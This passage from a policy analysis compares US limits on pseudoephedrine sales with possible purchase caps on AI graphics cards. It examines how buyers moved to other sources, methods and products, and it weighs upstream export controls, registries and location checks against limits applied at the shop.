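Oregon's experience was similar. In ten and a half months from October 2011, people with Oregon identification made more than 30,000 purchases in neighboring states, or nearly 2,900 a month. Doctors' prescriptions accounted for about 10,000 a month in roughly the same period. Most of the cross-border buyers cannot have been supplying Oregon labs, because police recorded only 11 lab incidents in the state in 2011, and most incidents in those years were dump sites or stored equipment. But all the pseudoephedrine that police could trace from Oregon labs came from neighboring states, usually Washington. So the remaining illegal supply was very small,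 and nearly all of it was displaced from Oregon to its neighbors.

Two of Mississippi's neighbors eventually helped close the gap by restricting sales to some out-of-state buyers. Arkansas's 2011 rule for people without local identification covered Mississippi's shoppers, and in 2012 Alabama required a prescription from anybody who lived in a prescription-only state. Producers in the prescription-only states seem to have rarely obtained pseudoephedrine through doctors. Police in Oregon and Mississippi knew of no lab that used prescribed pseudoephedrine, but investigators in one Missouri county had found at least three, with no sign that anybody had forged or improperly obtained the prescriptions.

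Buyers would get around a one-state cap on graphics cards in the same way, and probably faster, since a $2,500 card justifies a longer drive than a $7 box of tablets. They could get around a national cap by buying across the border or ordering online from abroad.

### Smaller batches in the United States

The clearest displacement by method within the United States was the spread of one-pot production after 2007. One-pot needs less pseudoephedrine, so the same legal 9-gram allowance went further. Among the labs that police seized from 2008 to 2011 and classified by type, about 74 percent used the family of methods that includes one-pot.

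Nobody can say how much of this the purchase limits caused. An easier method would have attracted users even without the limits, but the limits gave them more reason to conserve pseudoephedrine. The change also made each lab more dangerous to the person running it. According to GAO, one-pot production can cause more severe injuries than a larger lab, such as burns from the waist to the face. Lab counts don't reflect this difference because they treat every lab as equal.

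### Larger batches in Mexico, without pseudoephedrine

The bigger shift was to suppliers in Mexico. In January 2007, less than a year after the federal caps began, Franco already described a rapid increase in foreign suppliers. Mexican organizations dominated the American market by 2013, and DEA (2024) reported that producers in Mexico now make nearly all the methamphetamine sold in the United States.

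Mexico's own restrictions on pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009 made the ingredient hard to get in bulk, so those large producers also switched to the P2P method, which does not use it. Two decades of controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine had pushed the industry back to its original method, which motorcycle gangs used in the 1960s.

In 2013 the switch to P2P methamphetamine looked like a partial victory, because GAO described it as typically half as potent as the kind made from pseudoephedrine. That advantage did not last. DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) reports that average purity stayed near 95 percent through 2024, and Caulkins's *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission* (2025) describes the weaker form as largely a thing of the past. Cold medicine now plays almost no part in the drug Americans buy, since the DEA assessment found that more than 98 percent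 of the seized samples its chemists profiled for 2023 were made with some version of the P2P method.

The retail caps do not explain all of Mexico's gain. Dobkin and colleagues' estimates imply that the caps cut the national supply by something like 5 to 9 percent. If imports replaced all of that loss, the caps explain import growth equal to 5 to 9 percent of the market, and the rest of Mexico's gain had other causes. Mexican producers had scale and a better product, and their change of method followed restrictions on bulk chemicals, not limits on American pharmacy purchases. The retail record is therefore consistent with imports fully replacing a small loss in supply, but it does not show that the caps created a foreign industry.

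### The market in 2025 and 2026

Seizures of methamphetamine labs in the United States fell from 23,700 in 2004 to 60 in 2023, according to a federal database. The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas 2023 Efforts to Stop Methamphetamine Trafficking* separately reports that regional task forces seized about 5,000 labs in 2012 and 34 in 2023. Federal purchase limits hardly changed over those eleven years. According to the DEA, the labs declined because American producers could not match the quantity or quality of what Mexican organizations make on an industrial scale.

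Prices help explain this. Caulkins, using recent police reports, puts the average price of methamphetamine at about $46 for a single gram, $11 a gram by the ounce, and $4 a gram by the pound. Around 2012, diverted cold medicine cost between $15 and $50 per gram of pseudoephedrine, judging by the resale prices GAO reported. The ingredient alone cost more than the finished drug now costs by the ounce. Even at the ordinary shop price, about $3.50 a gram, the medicine cost nearly as much as the drug does by the pound. Home production could still look cheap to somebody who buys one gram at a time, but an ounce from a dealer is cheaper per gram than most of the alternatives and needs no lab.

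In the early 2000s, before the retail laws, undercover police paid an average of $49 for a gram of methamphetamine. That is well over $80 in 2025 money, so the real price seems to have fallen by nearly half. The two samples come from different sources, and neither price is adjusted for purity. Adjusting for it would probably make the fall larger. Purity barely drops on the way to the street, averaging 95.2 percent among high-level suppliers and 91.3 percent among street dealers in federal Sentencing Commission cases, so sellers rarely find it worth diluting the drug.

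Seizures are a less reliable guide, since they rise when police look harder. American police seized 133,392 kilograms in 2024, slightly less than in 2023, and the DEA's seizures fell by 27 percent, to 50,575 kilograms. Yet by July 2025 the DEA was warning of a surge in methamphetamine use (Barr and Levine, *DEA chief says meth surge 'frightens' him*, 2025). UNODC, the United Nations drug office, counts a threefold rise in seizures worldwide between 2014 and 2024, while the number of laboratories that governments dismantled fell by 94 percent. Part of that fall comes from a narrower definition of a laboratory, and part from a shift to fewer, larger sites in countries with weaker controls. The 2026 US National Drug Strategy still names Mexico as a source country for methamphetamine and fentanyl, according to *Trump's land-based drug war intensifies at the border with Mexico* (Mexico Daily Post,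 2026).

Users can also move between drugs. *Meth surge hits Palm Beach County as rising cocaine prices push users* (Hussey, 2026) reports that federal agents in the Florida county blame an unprecedented methamphetamine surge on the rising price of cocaine. The explanation is plausible, because cocaine sells for about $91 a gram, twice the price of methamphetamine, and Caulkins describes the two as filling broadly similar roles in the illegal market. However, it is the judgment of investigators in one place, and it describes users moving towards methamphetamine. A successful methamphetamine shortage would have sent them the other way, perhaps to cocaine, and methamphetamine deaths would then have understated the policy's harm.

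### What was gained when production left

If the same amount of methamphetamine reaches the same people, d is 1 for the drug. For the labs, d is much lower, at least inside the United States, and the labs caused harm that did not depend on how much methamphetamine people took.

GAO collected figures on the costs of methamphetamine labs. Removing the chemicals from an average lab cost between $2,500 and $10,000, and one Indiana police force estimated that its own time and equipment cost more than $2,000 per lab. Decontaminating an average-sized house or apartment afterwards cost around $50,000, which the owner had to pay because no federal money was available. Treating two burn patients from labs cost more than $2 million each, and one estimate attributed a quarter to a third of all burn patients to labs, though patients often hide the cause. In Missouri, officials confirmed that 1,279 children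 had been exposed to labs between 2006 and 2011. Of these, 653 went into state custody, and one county ran out of foster families.

Most of these costs disappear when a lab closes, even if its customers buy from an importer the next day. The purchase limits produced some of that saving between 2005 and 2007, and perhaps helped keep the later rebound below the 2004 peak. They contributed less to the near-disappearance of labs since 2014, which is due more to cheap imports. Some of the harm also moved to Mexico with the labs, so it does not appear in American statistics.

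An AI model produces the same output on a rented chip as on a card from a shop, so moving it to a rented chip does not reduce the harm. But the move could change who can notice the harm and stop it. A purchase log records only the sale, not how the card is used afterwards, and a substitute might be easier or harder to monitor than a purchased card.

### Renting GPUs over the internet

Cloud providers rent out GPUs by the hour, so customers can use them without owning them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, observe that this market has become large and powerful enough to support developing leading models. They call it a path of least resistance for buyers whom American export rules bar from owning the chips.

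For short jobs, renting is much cheaper than buying. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, roughly the middle of the range that smaller providers charged in 2025. An H100 running at half its peak speed does about 495 trillion operations a second, so the job of adapting a 27-billion-parameter model, which would keep one gaming card busy for almost two days, takes

1.6 × 10^19 ÷ (4.95 × 10^14) ≈ 32,000 seconds,

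or about nine hours, for less than $25. The $2,500 price of the card would buy 1,000 hours on an H100, about six weeks of constant use.

For long jobs, renting chips can cost more than buying gaming cards. The run of 10^25 operations that needs 3,000 gaming cards for a year would need about 640 H100s for the same time. Renting them would cost around $14 million, compared with $7.5 million to buy the cards. But the rental price includes fast links, housing, cooling and electricity, which the price of the cards does not, so anybody with the money would probably rent.

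Cloud providers can also monitor rented compute more closely than anyone can monitor a graphics card in someone's home. They meter each customer's use for billing and can limit or cut off access while a job is running, whereas a shop cannot take back a card it has sold. If a purchase limit sent buyers to the cloud, their use would be subject to more oversight.

How easily restricted buyers can get computing power elsewhere depends on whether providers know their customers. Tang and Tran report that actors linked to China have gained access to American chips through intermediaries and permissive jurisdictions, and that no dedicated controls existed for cloud services as of February 2026. Congress and the Commerce Department have since been working to extend export controls to remote access by foreign customers, but an American who rents a few GPUs may have to provide little more than a payment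 card.

Splitting is a problem for compute limits too. Proposed rules would make providers look more closely at jobs above some amount of computing. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted said that if a customer could divide a job among about ten clusters, the threshold would have to be about ten times lower to catch it. Straw purchasing gets around decongestant limits in the same way, using several people instead of several accounts. A compute provider at least has a continuing record to examine, but comparing accounts means collecting more data on lawful users, and a lower threshold would subject more of them to scrutiny.

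Tang and Tran expect that if cloud access becomes harder while chips remain obtainable, some customers will go back to owning hardware, because ownership is more predictable and less exposed to policy changes. Limiting shop sales strictly while regulating cloud access loosely, or the reverse, mainly moves buyers to the less restricted channel.

### Used cards and computers with shared memory

Used graphics cards are the cheapest substitute for new ones and the hardest to track. Nvidia's RTX 3090, which went on sale in 2020, has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to run Qwen3.8-27B in compressed form, and used ones commonly sold for well under $1,000 in 2025. Four of them have three times the memory of one RTX 5090 for about the same price or somewhat more, though they are slower and use more electricity. A cap on new cards would probably raise the price of used ones, which would encourage more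 owners to sell.

Tracking resales would require a registry of owners. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the American security think tank CNAS, proposed one for exported data-center GPUs, including reports of chips that owners resell, lose or destroy. It suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, at least while they made up a small part of the market. In a registry of gaming cards, almost all purchases would be that small.

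Restricted buyers could instead buy computers whose processor and graphics unit share one large pool of memory. These computers need no separate graphics card, so a limit on card purchases would not cover them. In March 2025, Apple began selling a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of shared memory for about $9,500. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI developers, followed that October with 128 gigabytes for $3,999.

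The Mac Studio's attraction is its memory capacity. Compressed to four bits per weight, the 748-billion-parameter model that Axel Labs demonstrated would take about 374 gigabytes. Twelve RTX 5090s could hold it, but they would cost $30,000 and take a year to buy under a cap of one a month. The largest Mac Studio could hold it for about a third of the price, and the buyer would need only one.

Speed is the drawback. To produce each token, a computer has to read most of the weights it is using from memory, so for a simple model

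tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the weights.

The RTX 5090 can read about 1,792 gigabytes a second from memory, the Mac Studio 819 and the DGX Spark 273. At those speeds, they can generate at most about 112, 51 and 17 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model compressed to 16 gigabytes. All three are fast enough for one person, but only the RTX 5090 is fast enough to serve many at once. The Mac Studio and DGX Spark, which use shared memory, are also much slower at training, so a buyer who switched to one would lose little when running a large open model but a lot when training one.

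A government could extend the limit to any computer with more than a set amount of memory, but the limit would then also cover machines that film editors, engineers and hospitals buy for other reasons. If it didn't, buyers who switched to these computers would no longer appear in the log.

### Smuggled data-center GPUs and Chinese chips

American buyers have little reason to use smugglers, since an ordinary American company can buy data-center GPUs legally. Smuggling matters for the foreign buyers whom export controls are meant to stop, some of whom also want gaming cards.

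Estimates of AI chip smuggling into China vary widely. In 2023, CNAS guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, plausibly the low thousands, and judged that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. Its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes smuggling as reportedly widespread and growing, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets. Neither source gives a firm count. Smuggled chips cost more than the legal price, and data-center GPUs are already far more expensive than gaming cards. The manufacturer and the American government lose sight of chips once they are diverted, so any buyer whom a gaming-card limit pushed into this trade would be harder to monitor than before.

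Legal sales now matter more than either. Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimate that the licensing policy of January 2026 would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, data-center GPUs with about the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. An RTX 5090 gaming card is 0.42 H100-equivalents, so the 300,000 cards that a ten-year stockpiling effort might collect would equal about 126,000 H100s. The licensed sales would supply nearly eight times as much computing power. Beijing may not let companies import that many H200s, since it has reportedly tied some approvals to purchases of domestic chips. Even so, a limit of one gaming card per American customer would restrict a minor route.

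Restricted buyers can switch to a different product, in this case Chinese-made chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. The million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese manufacturers expected to make in 2026, which puts domestic output in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia's chips still have better software, connections between chips and energy efficiency, so a developer who switches to Huawei probably pays more for the same work. American officials would also lose most of what they might have learned from the sale, because the maker, the seller and the user are all in China.

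China's development of its own chips only partly resembles the shift to P2P methamphetamine. Controls on pseudoephedrine gave producers a reason to develop a route that did not need it, and the inferior substitute eventually became the standard product. Tang and Tran similarly argue that each layer of monitoring may shorten the period in which China depends on American suppliers. But making an advanced chip is much harder than changing a precursor, and China was pursuing its own chips for other reasons. Some of the growth in its chip production would have happened without any controls, so that part should not count towards S.

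### Doing more with less computing

The closest GPU equivalent of one-pot production is software that needs less hardware, such as models compressed to fit on one card or training methods that tolerate slow connections. Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a dependable chokepoint because developers keep finding ways to use less computing, and it cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence. It also accepts that export controls limit the computing available to Chinese firms, so the savings have eased the shortage but not ended it.

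Most gains in software efficiency would happen without a retail limit on chips, because companies with all the chips they want still try to cut their costs, and they publish many of the results. These gains are therefore only partly displacement, but they weaken a cap in the same way whatever their cause. Anyone can download the software for free, and doing so leaves no record of a purchase.

| Substitute for a shop-bought card | Type of displacement | Cost | Ease of monitoring | Effect of a retail limit |
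|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud GPUs | Source | Cheaper for short jobs, dearer for constant use | Easier, if providers check identity | Towards oversight |
| Second-hand cards | Source | Cheaper | Harder | Away from it |
| Shared-memory computers | Product | Cheaper for large models, slower | Harder, unless the limit covers them | Away from it |
| Smuggled data-center GPUs | Source | Dearer | Harder | Away from it |
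| Chinese chips | Product | Probably dearer for the same work | Harder for American officials | Away from it |
| More efficient software | Method | Free | Harder | Away from it |

Cloud rental is the one substitute that would improve oversight, but the people most likely to choose it are those who don't mind a provider knowing who they are. A student who needs eight GPUs for a week would rent them and might be better off. Someone planning small-scale fraud has reason to prefer a used card, which is cheap, anonymous and powerful enough. The buyers left without a good alternative would be those who need many fast, closely linked GPUs, cannot pass a provider's checks and cannot afford smuggled chips, though gaming cards from a shop would not have served them well either.

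## Limits at the shop compared with controls on manufacturers and exporters

Purchase limits at the shop are the last chance to control a product before it reaches the public. A government could instead regulate the companies that make, import or export it, but according to premise 5, the shop is the better place to act. The United States regulated bulk suppliers of pseudoephedrine for about seventeen years before it capped how much each customer could buy.

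### Four laws and the gap each one left

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988, which took effect in August 1989, required companies that dealt in bulk ephedrine or pseudoephedrine to keep records of their sales, report suspicious ones and notify the government before large imports or exports. But Congress exempted tablets and capsules that companies could lawfully sell as medicine. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*, written in the mid-1990s, attributes the exemption to strong pressure from the industry. Within a month of the law, police found ephedrine tablets at a methamphetamine lab for the first time.

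One mail-order distributor in Pittsburgh diverted more than 9,000 pounds of those tablets to a criminal organization in southern California. Even if only a quarter of that weight was ephedrine, getting the same amount from shops under today's federal cap would take about 9,400 people, each buying the maximum every month for a year.

Congress responded with the Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993, which ended the exemption for tablets whose only active ingredient was ephedrine. The act also required distributors, importers and exporters to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which could revoke a registration without proving criminal intent. Traffickers then switched to pseudoephedrine tablets and to products that combined ephedrine with another medicine, according to the DEA's *U.S. Chemical Control*.

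The Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996 covered those products too, but it let shops keep selling ordinary cold medicine freely. Tablets counted as ordinary if a package held no more than 3 grams of pseudoephedrine, in blisters of no more than two tablets each (Federal Register, 2002). The Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000 lowered the threshold for a single retail purchase from 24 grams to 9 and also left blister packs exempt.

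| Law | In force from | What it brought under control | What it left exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | August 1989 | Bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine | Tablets and capsules |
| 1993 | April 1994 | Tablets containing only ephedrine | Pseudoephedrine tablets and ephedrine combinations |
| 1996 | October 1996 and October 1997 | Those products, above set quantities | Small blister packs sold in shops |
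| 2000 | October 2001 | Single purchases above 9 grams | Small blister packs sold in shops |
| 2005 | April and September 2006 | All retail sales, with a cap per person | Single packages of up to 60 milligrams |

Nobody seems to have dated the move to blister packs as precisely as the move to tablets. But the boxes straw purchasers later collected held about 2 grams each, small enough to have qualified for the exemption.

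This history gives premise 5 some support. When an upstream control exempts the consumer product, some buyers turn to shops, and only a rule there can stop them. The largest producers, however, did not need shops. In March 1994 customs inspectors at Dallas/Fort Worth airport seized 3.4 metric tons of ephedrine bound for a company in Mexico that did not exist. Investigators traced it to a supply chain involving more than 70 tons, which Czech manufacturers had made and three Swiss firms had brokered. Limits on American shoppers would not have affected this trade.

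### Shutting down two suppliers

The best evidence on what upstream enforcement can do comes from May 1995, when the DEA closed two large American suppliers of precursors. Franco names them as Clifton Pharmaceuticals, which had produced 25 metric tons of precursors, and Xpressive Looks International, whose network had distributed 830 million tablets. By one estimate, the two supplied more than half of the precursors that American methamphetamine producers used. That share is rough, because the DEA found that one rogue manufacturer had bought about 191 metric tons of bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 17 months and diverted most of it, which is hard to reconcile with an official estimate that Americans consumed 34 tons of methamphetamine in 1994.

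Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked price, purity, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests and drug tests before and after the May 1995 closures, mostly in California. The closures affected the whole market at once, so the economists could not compare states that had acted with states that had not, a comparison Dobkin later made for the retail laws. They used other drugs as a check, because a change in policing or hospital record-keeping should have affected the figures for heroin and cocaine as well. Hospital admissions and positive drug tests for those drugs did not change.

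The price of methamphetamine tripled, from about $30 to $100 a gram, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines and felony arrests for methamphetamine both halved, and treatment admissions fell by 35 percent. Among people arrested in San Diego, Los Angeles and San Jose, the share testing positive for methamphetamine fell by 55 percent. The later retail laws had no detectable effect on price, drug test results or arrests.

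The effects did not last. The price was back to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within eighteen. Because purity recovered much more slowly than price, buyers probably paid the old price for a weaker drug for about a year. Traffickers found other suppliers, and bulk ephedrine was still coming from abroad. Even so, closing two companies had a large benefit, keeping far more people out of hospital for a year or more, with almost no inconvenience to people with colds.

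Final regulations under the 1993 law took effect the same year as the closures, in August 1995, and James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu attributed the same fall in hospital admissions to them. The two explanations partly overlap, since Dobkin and Nicosia argued that the DEA could close the suppliers only because of the powers in the 1993 law. The data cannot show whether the law would have had the same effect without the raids.

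Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, even though drug use seemed to drop sharply. That makes it harder to believe d'Este's working paper, which credited the much weaker retail laws with cutting crime by about 10 percent. The 2021 published version may even have found the opposite, since a recent review lists its results as increases of about 3 percent in larceny, burglary and aggravated assault.

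### Counting successes

*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review by Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray, covers 26 studies, selected from 11,289 search results, that measured drug supply, use or harm after a change in precursor controls. Twenty of the studies were American. The reviewers judged 14 of the 37 interventions studied to be effective: 5 of the 10 rules for wholesalers, 7 of the 25 retail rules, and both closures of rogue companies. One closure was in the United States in 1995. The other was in Mexico in 2007, when the government acted against a pharmaceutical company accused of illegal imports. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine afterwards fell by 56 percent in Mexico and 48 percent in Texas.

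Giommoni and colleagues trace the failures to poor targeting and to adaptation:

- Some rules covered chemicals that producers were not using. In 2005 the United States regulated mixtures containing acetic anhydride, which heroin makers use, but they had mostly used the pure chemical, and the heroin market did not change.
- Others affected only small producers. The 2000 law and the 2006 federal caps fall into this group, since large producers did not depend on pharmacies.
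- In other cases suppliers found a new source. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, organized groups brought the medicine in from neighboring countries.

Half of the wholesale rules worked, compared with just over a quarter of the retail rules, but this is weak evidence against premise 5. If the two kinds of rule were equally likely to work, a gap at least this large in favor of wholesale rules would still appear about one time in five. The calculation also treats the 35 rules as independent, although many were successive phases of the same law or came into force within months of each other in the same place.

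The count also treats very different results as equal. The 1989 wholesale controls preceded a 93 percent rise in the price of heroin and a 35 percent fall in methamphetamine hospital admissions in California. Several retail rules count as successes because police seized fewer small labs, as in Oregon and Mississippi in 2005. The 1995 regulations and the 1995 closures count as two successes, although they probably explain the same collapse. Two successes out of two are also weak evidence of how often raids work, because governments choose which companies to raid and researchers choose which raids to study.

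Much of the evidence comes from one team. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) examines twelve studies led by James Cunningham, all of which use the same statistical method to detect breaks in monthly or quarterly figures. The paper praises the studies but finds that they sometimes assumed too readily when a rule would take effect and neglected other explanations for sudden changes. One of their most striking findings is that a 2006 American rule on sodium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine, doubled the price of cocaine and cut the number of past-year users by 32 percent. The paper calls for confirmation in other countries, because they all get their cocaine from South America and a real shortage should have shown up in many of them.

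The review found that retail rules in North America reduced small-scale production while price and purity stayed the same. One of its studies, by Freylejer and Orr (2023), suggests why. State retail laws raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 percent. But imports' share of the market rose from about 60 percent to between 75 and 85 percent near the Mexican border, and from 40 percent to between 60 and 75 percent in the areas farthest from it. The added imports offset 62 to 83 percent of the price rise that would otherwise have followed. This shift to imports is larger than the fall in lab seizures alone would imply, so the seizure data may understate how much the retail laws helped Mexican producers.

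Producers also found substitutes under wholesale controls, though later and after a larger initial effect. Giommoni and colleagues think this explains why the effects of controls on methamphetamine faded within two years, while those of some controls on cocaine and heroin lasted longer. Methamphetamine producers can change ingredients and move their labs, whereas cocaine producers have fewer alternatives.

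### The makers of graphics cards

Reporters at *The Oregonian*, a newspaper in Portland, found in 2004 that nine factories made most of the world's supply of drug precursors. According to a summary of the investigation in Correctional News, *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, traffickers who depend on a manufactured product are uniquely vulnerable to government pressure. In the 18 months to the end of 1995, the DEA and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine on its way to drug cartels.

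The supply of graphics cards is even more concentrated. Nvidia, AMD and Intel design nearly all gaming cards sold in the United States, with Nvidia far ahead, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's best chips. Replacing these companies would take years and many billions of dollars, while a new ephedrine supplier could take over within months. If the effects of the 1995 closures faded because suppliers were easy to replace, the effects of controls on chip makers should last longer.

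Controls on manufacturers and exporters of graphics cards would act more slowly than the 1995 closures, which emptied the market quickly because labs used up their ingredients and soon needed more. A halt in sales would leave every existing card working, and owners would mainly notice higher prices for used ones.

### The export rule and the word "marketed"

The main upstream control on GPUs is American export law, which includes an exemption much like the one for tablets. Under Commerce Department rules issued in October 2023, a chip needs a license for export to China if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. This figure is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Some less powerful chips also need a license, depending on how much performance they pack into a given area, but chips below the 4,800 threshold are exempt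 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centers.

At 16 bits, the RTX 5090 scores

419 × 16 = 6,704,

so it needs a license, whatever its maker calls it. An H100 scores about 15,800. Gaming cards above the line can still qualify for a license exception, under which the seller notifies the Commerce Department before exporting and the department decides whether to insist on a full license. According to IAPS, writing before GPT-5, Chinese buyers had partial access to top gaming cards as a result, along with some illegal supply.

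Nvidia responded by designing cards that fell below the threshold. For China it made the RTX 5090D, a variant of the 5090 advertised at 2,375 trillion AI operations a second, compared with 3,352 for the standard card. Converted in the same way as the standard card's figure, that gives a score of 4,750, just below the threshold. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the 5090D with a version that had 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Designing cards this way is legal, and the rule worked to some extent, since the cards sold in China were slower than the American ones. But the 5090D also shows that a manufacturer can design a product to fall just under a threshold.

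The export status of the top gaming cards in late 2026 is less certain than the 2023 rules suggest. *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, a December 2025 overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that exceptions for GPUs require case-by-case analysis and that the Trump administration had rescinded a broader rule in May 2025 without yet replacing it. No later rule appears to have freed the RTX 5090 from licensing, and Micro Center's pledge form in October 2026 makes sense only if exports of the card were still restricted. But since January 2026, officials have been willing to consider licenses for the much more powerful H200, which makes strict limits on gaming cards harder to justify.

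Defining a consumer chip is the hardest part of any such rule. The test of how a company "designed or marketed" a chip depends on intentions and advertising, which a company can change more easily than the chip itself. A technical test would have to separate consumer chips from server chips by measurable features, and the gaming cards people want most score highest on those features. IAPS knew of no proposed technical definition that could withstand chip designers trying to get round it, and it advised keeping the marketing test for now. Press reports had already described Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards with more memory or a shape better suited to servers, so a card can change category after it leaves the factory.

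IAPS recommended that companies do more of the work. The government would refuse license exceptions to buyers on its restricted list, and sellers would have to check their customers as a condition of exporting. GPU makers would void the warranties of gaming cards that turned up in data centers in countries of concern and design gaming cards to be more clearly different from data-center ones. Nvidia already has a commercial reason to make the cards more distinct, because it earns more when a company buys data-center GPUs instead of gaming cards. IAPS also urged Congress to raise the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rules, from $191 million to the $223 million the bureau had requested for 2025.

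Export law has an advantage over a purchase log because it continues to apply to hardware after it is sold. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises data-center operators that American controls apply to a GPU in perpetuity, so a later owner or host can break the law by dealing in an illegally exported one. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison.

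### Nvidia's mining limiter

A manufacturer can also change what the product does. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards. Its RTX 3060, which went on sale that February at $329, came with software that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half without slowing games. Nvidia also began selling separate cards for miners, hoping they would buy those instead.

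Nvidia said that the card's driver, chip and built-in firmware checked one another, so that nobody could simply remove the limit. Within weeks the company accidentally released a test driver that let some cards mine at full speed. Nvidia still extended the limiter to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards from May 2021. That summer, developers of mining software recovered part of the lost speed. In early 2022 hackers who had stolen data from Nvidia demanded that the company remove the limiter, and in May 2022 a popular mining program restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Four months later Ethereum stopped using miners.

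The limiter therefore slowed mining on the affected cards for over a year, with gaps. Nobody appears to have measured whether it left more cards for gamers. Cards with the limiter still sold for well above their list prices during 2021, but prices might have been higher without it. Nvidia sold roughly $550 million worth of its special mining cards in the fiscal year to January 2022, so some miners did buy those instead.

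A similar limiter for AI would be harder to target. Ethereum mining was one known calculation with a recognizable pattern, and almost no gamer needed it. AI models rely on multiplying large tables of numbers, but so do the image-sharpening features in modern games, video editing software and much scientific work, so limiting that kind of calculation would slow ordinary uses too. Restricting memory would be simpler, since memory limits which models fit on a card, but Nvidia would have to sell worse cards to everyone to hinder a few buyers.

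Unlike any shop rule, the limiter applied to every new card of those models worldwide, whoever bought it, so buyers gained nothing by splitting orders among straw purchasers. It failed because people changed the software, and one capable developer could do that for all miners at once.

### Registries, location checks and cluster reports

Other proposals would track chips after sale. A purchase log covers only the first buyer, a weakness that a registry of owners would address. CNAS proposed such a registry for exported data-center GPUs, where a few thousand organizations hold most of the stock. Extending it to gaming cards would mean registering millions of households. Owners could easily file false entries or none at all, and this would be hard to detect because officials cannot inspect homes.

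Location checks would let a chip prove roughly where it is. The chip holds a secret key, and a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with the key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so for a reply that takes t milliseconds

distance ≤ 100 × t kilometers.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 15 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of it, which rules out mainland China. Slow networks can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method can raise a false alarm but should not wrongly clear a chip, provided that the chip's key stays inside it.

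The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require makers to build location checks into export-controlled chips and report any that appeared to have been diverted. Nvidia opposed mandatory tracking features, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspicions that its H20 chips already contained such features, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia later developed optional location software for data-center GPUs. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January.

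A location check can't detect domestic misuse. It can show that a card is in Ohio rather than Shenzhen, but a fraudster's card in Ohio would pass.

Cluster reporting comes closer to the harm that premise 3 leaves open, which is training a large model from scratch. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told owners of very large computing clusters to report them to the government. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data center with fast internal links. By the 16-bit measure, that is about 101,000 H100s, or

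10^20 ÷ (4.19 × 10^14) ≈ 239,000 RTX 5090s.

About 20,000 people would each have to buy a card a month for a year to supply that many, at a total cost of nearly $600 million. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A treaty threshold like the one Scher and colleagues propose would be more than 6,000 times lower than the order's, and would start to affect hobbyists with a few dozen cards.

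A reporting rule of this kind applies to whoever runs the finished cluster, regardless of who bought the cards, so splitting purchases among many buyers does not evade it. Operators might still evade it by splitting the cluster across sites, so low-communication training is a bigger concern for this rule than straw purchasing.

### What is left for the shop

With cold medicine, checks on customers caught small producers who bought a few boxes at a time, whom upstream controls had missed. Congress had left that gap on purpose to keep the medicine easy to buy, but the small producers did enough harm to justify closing it. The comparable gap for graphics cards is the person who does harm with one or two. A retail cap cannot close it, because it must let everybody buy at least one card. For anyone who needs thousands of cards, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the owner of the building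 are all easier to watch than the shops. Premise 5 is therefore weak for GPUs, although the upstream measures have not been very successful either.

Neither a new sales log nor a new design requirement affects cards already sold. If sales are steady and a card lasts about five years, a rule that applies only to new cards covers 20 percent of the cards in use after one year and 40 percent after two. The share of computing power covered would be somewhat higher, since newer cards are faster.

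## The burden on lawful buyers

Premise 6, that the gain outweighs the burden on lawful buyers, may hold for a weak control that burdens them very little and fail for a strong one that makes life harder for millions of people. An honest buyer may pay more, spend time proving who they are, or go without. Shops have to train their staff and lock up the goods. Police can read the purchase records, and they occasionally suspect the wrong person. The time and money are easy enough to estimate roughly, but nobody seems to have put a value on the privacy that decongestant buyers lost or on the harm of being wrongly suspected.

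### At the pharmacy counter

The main burden of the federal limits is lost time. If showing identification and signing takes two minutes, and a shopper's time is worth $20 an hour, the 15.5 million sales that passed through NPLEx in 2011 took about 516,000 hours, worth some $10 million, or 67 cents a sale. By GAO's figures, that amount would pay to remove the chemicals from 1,000 to 4,000 labs.

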